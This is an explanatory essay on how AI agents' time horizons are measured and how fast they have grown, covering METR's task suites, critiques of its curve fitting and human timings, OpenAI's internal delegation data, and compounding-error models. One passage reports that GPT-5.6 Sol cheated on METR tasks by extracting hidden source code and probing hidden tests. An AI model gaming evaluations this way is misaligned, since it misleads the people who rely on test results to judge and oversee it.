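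METR makes the same point, and adds that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the problem by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources are limited or the environment changes as the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But they had improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, so the tidiness seems to inflate the measured horizon more than its growth rate. However, even the messiest task in a suite that a program can score is fairly tidy, so the result is weak evidence about tasks like the crowded chart in Epoch's trial.

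*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) raises a different problem, which is that a small number of tasks decide a result. The best agents of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's first suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Most of the HCAST tasks around that length were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, and their topics were public. A developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. The post also notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had a horizon of only 59 minutes. It solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, of which the post counts just six, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

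One of the METR paper's authors replied that the limited number and distribution of tasks was near the top of their list of reasons why people overrate or misinterpret time horizons. The change to version 1.1 raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the models had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance variation between runs. If two models' intervals overlap, a 50% difference between their horizons is weak evidence of a real difference.

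The post also suggests that the logistic curve may create the exponential growth in METR's graph. This objection is weaker, because a METR employee tried a deliberately crude alternative curve in the comments and the growth was still exponential. The employee's explanation is that the tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and that models' plain scores on them rise at a steady rate.

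The choice of curve can still distort a single agent's horizon. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, reports that editing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the best-fitting curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length. Because the measure can fall when an agent does better, it is too imprecise to rank agents with similar horizons, though it can distinguish a two-hour horizon from a twenty-minute one.

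### How good are the human times?

The measurement also depends on how long people take to complete each task. In the original study, people made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 succeeded. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, even though a failed attempt is some evidence that the task takes longer than those times suggest. METR also treats these averages as exact.

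ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for these problems. Accounting for the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models alike doesn't change the ratios between their horizons. One untested possibility is that METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could affect the growth rate too.

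METR says its times likely err in the other direction too, overestimating how long an expert needs, because its contractors have much less context than people who do equivalent work every day. These biases don't simply cancel out, since they concern different people. The failed attempts matter more for estimating what an outside contractor could do, while the lack of context matters more to an employer comparing an agent with its own experienced staff.

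*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates human completion times from models' results, which is cheaper than timing people. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models pass it, uses METR's tasks to learn how difficulty relates to human time, and then applies that relation to benchmarks that nobody has timed. The conversion assumes, much as METR's formula does, that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

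### Is every doubling the same size?

Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 models. They kept the logistic curve but replaced log₂ t in the formula with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. They allowed the spline to rise faster in some places than in others, but never to fall. All the models share the same f, so it provides a single conversion from human time to difficulty for AI.

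The table is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For the models, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is on average barely harder than one that takes 5 minutes. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

To check that the spline wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left some families of tasks out of the fit and predicted the models' results on them. On average, the new curves predicted better than a METR-style logistic curve on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models of GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the reanalysis mostly changes how to interpret progress from a few years ago. Nguyen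 and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their reanalysis gives a reason for caution about the future, because the line could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the horizons from the pair's own improved method did. METR's procedure may therefore have measured general ability on its tasks more accurately than it measured a length of time, which is another reason not to treat a horizon as a direct measure of endurance.

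### Can any scale of capability have real units?

Lewis goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI capability has meaningful units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. Time horizons seem to have the same problem, even though minutes are real units. METR later estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability rises in proportion to minutes, the improvement between these two versions was larger than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe.

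Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in models' horizons is partly explained by how long people take to do tasks. The time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, and a less able person may take some constant multiple of the time a more able one does. Steady improvement in a model would then appear as exponential growth in its horizon. On METR's suite, each extra six percentage points of plain score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. A task's length would also depend on the people METR hired to time it, so a two-hour task would become a one-hour or four-hour task with different people.

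This is a good objection to saying that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable. It doesn't undermine the narrower claim that an agent passes about half of the tasks in a particular suite that took a particular group of contractors two hours. Lewis also accepts that a higher score usually means a better model, but the scores can't measure how much better.

The objection also makes it harder to test the claim that intelligence and agency are separate capacities that grow at different speeds. GPQA scores and time horizons both rose a great deal between late 2023 and late 2025, but we can't tell from the numbers which improved more.

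## How fast has that length grown since 2024, and does the growth carry over to ordinary work?

The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, had a 50% time horizon of under four minutes. By late 2026 the best horizons on METR's tasks had reached about a human working week. But in October 2026, agents still failed more than half of the tasks from OpenAI's researchers that would take a person two to four hours.

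### From four minutes to a working week

The estimates up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from version 1.1 of METR's suite, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra. The table leaves out many models in between.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
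| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The horizon grew about ninetyfold in the 32 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, but unevenly. It hardly changed in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then grew twelvefold in the 9 months from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

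The figures for 2026 are much less certain. METR's David Rein called the Opus 4.6 measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The raw results are easier to interpret than the fitted curve. The suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

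METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it designed its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold.

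METR's next update, in November, added the much longer tasks it needed. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

This growth surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, or a working week. By March Cotra thought 24 hours was too low. Forecasts have also been too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of two to four hours, depending on the version of the task suite.

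### Why the doubling time has several values

METR has published doubling times ranging from seven months to 89 days. They differ mainly because they cover different periods and use different sets of tasks.

| Models covered | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
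| Since 2023 | Version 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | Version 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | With much longer tasks | 3.6 months | 10 times |

A trend that starts in 2024 excludes most of the slow period after GPT-4 but includes the jump that followed. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled six times in 18 months, or about once every 91 days, which is close to METR's figure of 89 days.

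The change of suite increased the measured growth rate because it lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out 21 months later, the horizon doubled about four times on the original suite, or once every five months. On version 1.1 it doubled nearly six times, or once every three and a half months. METR also moved to new testing software, but this had little effect. When METR ran three models on the new suite with both the old and new software, each model's two horizons differed by at most three minutes.

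Some of the jump in 2024 may come from using task length as the scale. If tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, as Nguyen and Fithian found, a modest improvement can carry a model across that whole range. The jump from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet crossed most of it. This can't explain the later growth from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Opus 4.5, which was entirely above that range. That growth took nine months, a doubling every 3.7 months.

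The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. Those limits imply roughly fiftyfold and fivefold growth per year, so a long-range forecast from this trend could be wrong by a very large factor. But the whole interval is below seven months, so growth has almost certainly been faster than in the years before 2024, although we don't know by how much.

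Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. Developers can quickly multiply the computing power they use for a method while it is a small part of the budget, but not once it is a large part. The November figure shows no slowdown yet. METR has found that an exponential curve fits the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line does. It also points out that a curve that eventually levels off looks exponential in its early part, so the good fit doesn't rule out a later slowdown.

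A separate benchmark, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, gives a similar rate. It covers 17 unusual machine-learning problems, such as training a program to recognise a star or a triangle in a cloud of scattered points. The benchmark's creator could not afford to time people, so four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need. On those estimates, the horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. The absolute figures are doubtful, because the creator's own time estimates for three of the tasks were three to eight times lower than the models'. But rescaling all the models' estimates to match the creator's lengthened the doubling time only to 5.7 months.

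The same data show a weakness in using human time to measure difficulty. GPT-5 had a shorter horizon when the pass mark was 90% or 95% than when it was 25% or 50%. The creator suggests that a high score on one task may require a clever insight and little code, while a pass on another may require only a lot of routine code. Both might take a person equally long, but a model would have a big advantage on the second.

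### Other kinds of task in 2025

Most of this evidence concerns software. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine benchmarks, using published scores and measured or estimated times for people to complete the tasks. For benchmarks where METR had only a model's overall score, it assumed that success rates fell with task length as steeply as on its own suite, then calculated the time horizon that would produce that score.

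Software, mathematics contests and science questions all had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, but they were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, doubling roughly every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

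Inaccurate mouse clicks may account for some of the lag in computer use. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of failures to them. METR doubts that clicks explain the lag on the other benchmark, WebArena, where the agent can read the structure of a web page as text. Models have since caught up, and by 2026 GPT-6 Astra could complete most of the tasks in a later version of OSWorld.

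On this scale, science exams and multi-step software tasks were fairly close together in 2025, and computer use was the outlier. This complicates the idea that models are good at exams and bad at all multi-step tasks. Models may do so well on exams partly because each question takes an expert a fairly short time. The comparison is rough because the best models did almost as well on the longer questions in GPQA Diamond as on the shorter ones, so there is no clear question length at which their success rate falls to half.

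Models' scores on questions about videos depended little on the video's length, and their success at freelance coding jobs had no significant relation to the job's price. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the task, because a question about an hour of film may still depend on only a few moments. A large input is therefore not enough to make a task long in the way that causes agents to fail.

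METR expected all these benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, since benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, and developers can train on similar ones. It did not know how big the difference was, or whether performance on real work would lag by a constant factor or improve more slowly.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has since published data on real work. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

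A second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported success rates in November. Among delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23% without intervention in March and 46% in October. The two posts are compatible, because a system can finish some tasks that take several days and still fail about half of those that take a few hours. But anyone who read only the September announcement would probably expect a higher success rate.

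Success also varied greatly with the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a model after training.

The doubling from 23% to 46% may misstate how much agents improved because, as OpenAI cautions, researchers changed what they delegated over those months. In September the company said agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. If the tasks of two to four hours also became harder, the figures understate the improvement. But researchers may also have learned which jobs agents do well and delegated more of those, in which case the figures overstate it.

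With that reservation, if β is 0.6 in METR's formula, going from 23% to 46% on tasks of a fixed length in seven months requires the horizon to grow by about 1.75 doublings, or one doubling every four months. Performance on real research tasks at OpenAI may therefore have been improving at close to METR's benchmark rate, from a much lower level.

Newer models also speed up work in which a person stays involved. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a model-training script, working with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a large gain for models released less than six months apart. However, a script's speed is easy to measure, so the pilot is weak evidence about work whose quality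 is hard to judge.

### Naam's case against the charts

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company data should replace extrapolations from benchmarks. Naam contends that testers need tasks a machine can mark as a success or a failure, so they choose clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work.

Naam measures the difference by comparing 80% horizons. METR had not measured all the relevant models, so Naam estimates their horizons from their Epoch Capabilities Index scores. The estimates for the models that OpenAI and Google used are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, which Naam takes from the documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The estimate for the best model available on 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12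 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam also compares these data with *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecast very rapid progress towards superhuman AI. The scenario's forecast 80% horizons are more than 110 times as long as those inside either company. Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

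The gap looks especially large at an 80% success rate. If GPT-6 Astra has about even odds on a 40-hour task, and OpenAI's agents have nearly even odds on tasks of around three hours, the ratio is roughly 14, which is still large but less than half the ratio of 33 at 80%. The ratio depends on the success rate because success falls more gradually with task length in real work. At OpenAI, the 50% horizon seems to be more than ten times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times on METR's suite.

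This flatness helps explain why agents fail. If an 80% horizon is 12 minutes, agents fail one in five tasks that would take a person 12 minutes, and length can't be the main problem with tasks that short. Missing context or unclear instructions are more likely causes, and both would be rare in METR's suite, where every task comes with a full description. The flatness also helps reconcile the slow growth in Naam's 80% horizon with the rapid rise on longer tasks. Agents could be getting much better at tasks that take an afternoon while still failing a persistent share of short ones.

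One of the three objections Naam considers is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the best basis for estimating horizons. The conversion is rough, but it does not seem to cause the gap. A 50% horizon of 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra would normally go with an 80% horizon of about 7 to 10 hours, which is at least 33 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so that data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best agents can do. This could explain some of the 133-fold gap, which compares the companies' agents with the best model from any developer, but not the 33-fold gap, for which Naam matched the models. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a report on the company.

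The third objection is that some of the tasks people delegate are impossible, which affects the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If nobody could do 15% of the tasks, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.6, the impossible tasks alone would make its measured 80% horizon about five times shorter, but its 50% horizon only about one and a half times shorter. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of Naam's gap, though a 15% share would still leave a factor of six or seven unexplained.

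The two measures may also use different people's times, which could matter as much as these three differences. If OpenAI's two to four hours are for its own researchers, who know the code, they can't be compared directly with the times of METR's contractors, who were 5 to 18 times slower than METR's own maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours would take a METR contractor 15 to 54 hours, and the 14-fold gap at a 50% success rate could disappear.

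Naam's figures are strong evidence against using METR's hours to decide what to delegate to an agent in a real workplace, though they do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

Newsroom America reports that there is no agreement on what the difference between OpenAI's data and METR's original suite means. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-check work will remain difficult to establish.

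### Which readings the growth supports

The length of task that agents can finish grew from about five minutes to about a week in two and a half years. The strong dissociation reading predicted that it would stay short while exam scores rose, so the reading was wrong about software tasks with a clear test of success. Someone could still defend it for work that needs judgement, where models were weaker than people on METR's newest tasks. But the share of real tasks that agents completed at OpenAI doubled in seven months, which is too fast for a fixed inability.

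All three other readings are compatible with rapid growth. If errors on single steps cause the failures, halving the error rate would roughly double the length of the tasks an agent can finish, so a steady fall in errors would produce exponential growth. Better scaffolds could also have lengthened the horizons, since METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model and measures the two together. *How to game the METR plot* supports the training reading by pointing out that developers have been training models on the same kinds of work that make up METR's suite.

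OpenAI's breakdown fits the simplest version of the training explanation less well. Developers have put great effort into training models to write code, yet agents failed three-quarters of the complex inference coding tasks and did much better at checking on training runs. The coding tasks may have been harder. The trend can't show which explanation is right, because developers improved single-step accuracy, scaffolds and training over the same years.

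## Can small errors that add up explain the failures?

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks, because a long task gives it many chances to make one. Simple arithmetic can show how quickly this effect grows, but only if every step is equally risky and agents never repair their mistakes. Experiments contradict both assumptions.

### One chance to fail at every step

Suppose a task has n steps and the agent must get all of them right. If it gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on the others, it gets the first two right with probability p × p and the first three with probability p × p × p. For the whole task:

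P(success) = pⁿ

Success falls to a level s after n = ln s / ln p steps, which follows from setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms. For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, n = −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

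On a test of 100 questions, a model with 99% accuracy would miss about one, and a model with 99.9% accuracy would usually miss none. Their scores would be almost the same, but the second model could finish tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy doubles the length of task a model can finish, and the next doubling takes only another quarter of a point. Time horizons could therefore keep growing exponentially even as gains in single-step accuracy shrank.

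People more often use this formula to argue that language models will never manage long tasks. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models produce text one token at a time). Both conclusions depend on the assumptions being true.

### Ord's half-life

METR's tasks do not come divided into steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore used minutes of human working time instead. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, provided it has not failed already. This chance is the hazard rate, and a constant one gives:

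P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the human time for the task and T is the agent's 50% horizon. The chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by T, so T acts as a half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The predicted chance of finishing an hour's work is the same whether we treat it as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

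The model also predicts the horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Ord drew constant-hazard curves over METR's results for six agents. They fitted some agents better than METR's logistic curves and others worse, but the overall fit was about as good, with one number to estimate for each agent instead of two. Ord did not test the fit formally, and the 80% horizons are evidence against a constant hazard, which predicts that they should be about a third of the 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which means that agents fail short tasks more often than a constant hazard predicts.

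The constant-hazard model fits people even less well. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the model predicts about 0.4%. Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which understates the mismatch. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve may mix the results of more and less able people.

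In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds one number, k, to the formula:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task gets longer. Every model's k was below 1, typically around 0.6, and the figure for people was about 0.37. The choice of curve matters a great deal away from the 50% horizon, as these predictions for an agent with a two-hour horizon show:

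| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 minutes | 1 minute 44 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 20% |
| METR's logistic curve, β = 0.6 | 24 minutes | 36 seconds | 23% |

METR's data fit the last two curves about equally well. Ord concludes that nobody really knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability, although much useful work requires at least that level of reliability.

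### Does the risk really fall during a task?

A falling hazard can come from mixing easy and hard tasks, even if the agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Suppose an agent has a constant risk of failure within each task, with a half-life of ten minutes on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its overall success rate would be 61% on 20-minute tasks, 47% on one-hour tasks and still 44% on two-hour tasks. The curve flattens because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks by the one-hour mark, so almost all its successes on longer tasks come from the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

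*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the problem is general. If a model's β in METR's curve is below about 0.69, its 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, and the risk within each task could be falling, constant or rising. More data of the same kind would not show which. All but one of the 20 models that Zhao analysed from version 1.1 of METR's data had a β below that threshold.

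Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's risk of failure per minute is constant. To pass a one-hour task twice, an agent has to work for two hours without failing, the same as to pass a two-hour task once. If the risk is constant, the two should be equally likely. If agents pass both one-hour runs more often than they pass a single two-hour run, the risk is probably rising as the task goes on.

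Zhao found no model with a clearly falling risk. The results indicated a rising risk for all five of the strongest models in METR's original data, including o3 and GPT-5. The evidence from version 1.1 is weaker. Nine of the ten strongest models showed a rising risk when Zhao used all the tasks, but none clearly did when Zhao used only those on which METR had timed people. Zhao also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which METR's data cannot confirm. Even a clearly rising risk could mean either that agents do worse as they go on or that tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for agents.

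An agent's risk of failure seems to differ greatly from task to task, since GPT-5 passed some tasks near its horizon on every run and failed others on every run. Researchers need to run the same task at several lengths to find out whether the risk also changes during a task.

### A long task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that they could lengthen without making any step harder. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 20 and "river" is −5, the total goes from 0 to 20 and then to 15. The words determine each step and the dictionary contains all the necessary information, so the task tests only whether the model can carry out a plan.

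The first experiment tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (connection strengths), which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If a model had a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would not fall to 50% until turn 69. To fall below 50% by turn 15, its accuracy must average less than about 95.5% per turn.

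Accuracy also fell as the run went on, although earlier mistakes didn't count against later turns. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong.

This could have happened because the text had become long, or because it now contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models did worse than on the first turn, so length alone lowered their accuracy. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell further. The researchers call this effect of earlier mistakes "self-conditioning", and suggest that it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a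 text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

Larger models lasted for many more turns, although the smaller ones already had all the knowledge the task required. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100, so increasing size largely solved the problem of length. But these models still showed self-conditioning, getting worse when their history contained errors.

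Reasoning before answering stopped earlier errors from making later ones more likely. Versions of Qwen3 trained to write out their reasoning were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Their training may have steered them toward correct answers more than likely ones. They also worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers. Removing old turns from the text helped models that did not reason, but this works only when the old turns contain nothing the model will need. Telling models to check their previous total gave mixed results, because they sometimes made new mistakes while checking or ran out of room for more text.

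A second experiment gave each model many words at once and measured how many it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models failed beyond about six words. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made one error in about 9,750 steps (99.99% accuracy) and Gemini one in about 540 (99.8%). An ordinary exam would not reveal that difference.

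Adding numbers is unlike most work, and a scaffold with a calculator would make the task trivial. Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in records of failed runs on more realistic benchmarks. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on a set of simulated household tasks. These estimates are judgements based on other people's notes on the failures. An agent may also repeat a bad search because it has no better idea, rather than because its earlier mistakes influenced it.

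Whether a model writes down its place in a task also seems to matter. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which tested the same Qwen3 models, a counter the model wrote down stayed correct. In another team's task of 196 tool calls, the model had to count the rounds without writing the number down, and it lost count.

Newer models still do worse as steps accumulate, at least on some tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asks models to write code for three-dimensional scenes in which each stage has to set off the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was roughly a fifth of its score with a few. The same model declined much less when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI, so the decline depends on more than the model itself. Unlike the running total, these scenes may also get harder to design as the chain grows, apart from the added chances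 to slip.

### What recovery does to the arithmetic

In the pⁿ model, one mistake ruins the task. Suppose instead that an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step but, once its work contains an error, a 50% chance of repairing it at each later step. Let x be the probability that the work is in error. This probability settles at the level where new errors and repairs balance:

0.01 × (1 − x) = 0.5 × x

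The solution is x = 0.01 / 0.51, or about 2%. The chance that the work is wrong reaches this level within a few steps and stays there, so the work is correct about 98% of the time after 1,000 steps, and also after 2,000. Without repairs, the agent would have only a 0.004% chance of success after 1,000 steps.

This result depends on every error eventually being repairable. If half of the agent's errors are permanent, it makes a permanent error about once every 200 steps, and its 50% length is 138 steps, only twice the length with no repairs. If only one error in a hundred is permanent, the 50% length is about 6,900 steps. For long tasks, the rate of permanent errors matters much more than the overall error rate.

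Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often agents repair their own mistakes. They collected 1,259 runs of agents working on websites and in desktop software. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%. Repairs were quick, typically taking two steps on desktop tasks and three on websites.

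This 52% is the share of errors that agents repaired before the run ended, so it can't be used as the 50% chance per step in the example. Errors that remained at the end are closer to permanent errors, and they made up almost half the total. Recovery in these runs was therefore far too weak to make length irrelevant.

But models are making fewer errors and repairing a larger share of them. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 1.9 errors per run and repaired 46% of them, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about 1.0 and repaired 66%. Unrepaired errors fell from about 1.05 per run to 0.35, and making fewer errors contributed slightly more to that drop than repairing a larger share.

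Agents completed 60% of the tasks on which they repaired every error, 18% of those on which they repaired only some, and 21% of those on which they repaired none. Unrepaired errors are clearly harmful but not always fatal, whereas the pⁿ model treats every one as fatal. The 60% is also a problem for the model, because the other 40% of these runs failed even though the agent had fixed every error the researchers found. The researchers may have missed some errors, or the agents may have run out of steps.

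After repairing one error, agents repaired 76% of later errors of the same type but only 48% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues think the agents learned from the first repair. But some types of error may be easier to repair than others, which would produce the same difference.

An agent also has to notice an error before it can deliberately correct it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence against the mistake had appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Failed runs contain few successful repairs, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents recover in general, but they show that many failures were avoidable with information the agents already had.

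An unnoticed error can spoil later work that is otherwise correct. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that build on an early mistake, such as a missing filter in a database query, as if it were correct. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, failures to recall, manage or build on earlier work made up 52% of all failures for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Kimi-K2.6. In the most common type of these failures, the model carried out the current step correctly but started from a wrong earlier result.

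### Predicting a long task from its parts

If small errors explain the failures, an agent's results on the parts of a long task should predict its result on the whole. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a direct test of this. Researchers would divide a task into checkable stages, such as finding a bug, changing the data model and passing the tests. They would run the same agent with the same scaffold on each stage, starting from a correct state, and multiply the stage success rates to predict how often it should complete the whole task. To test this prediction, they would then let the agent attempt the whole task by itself.

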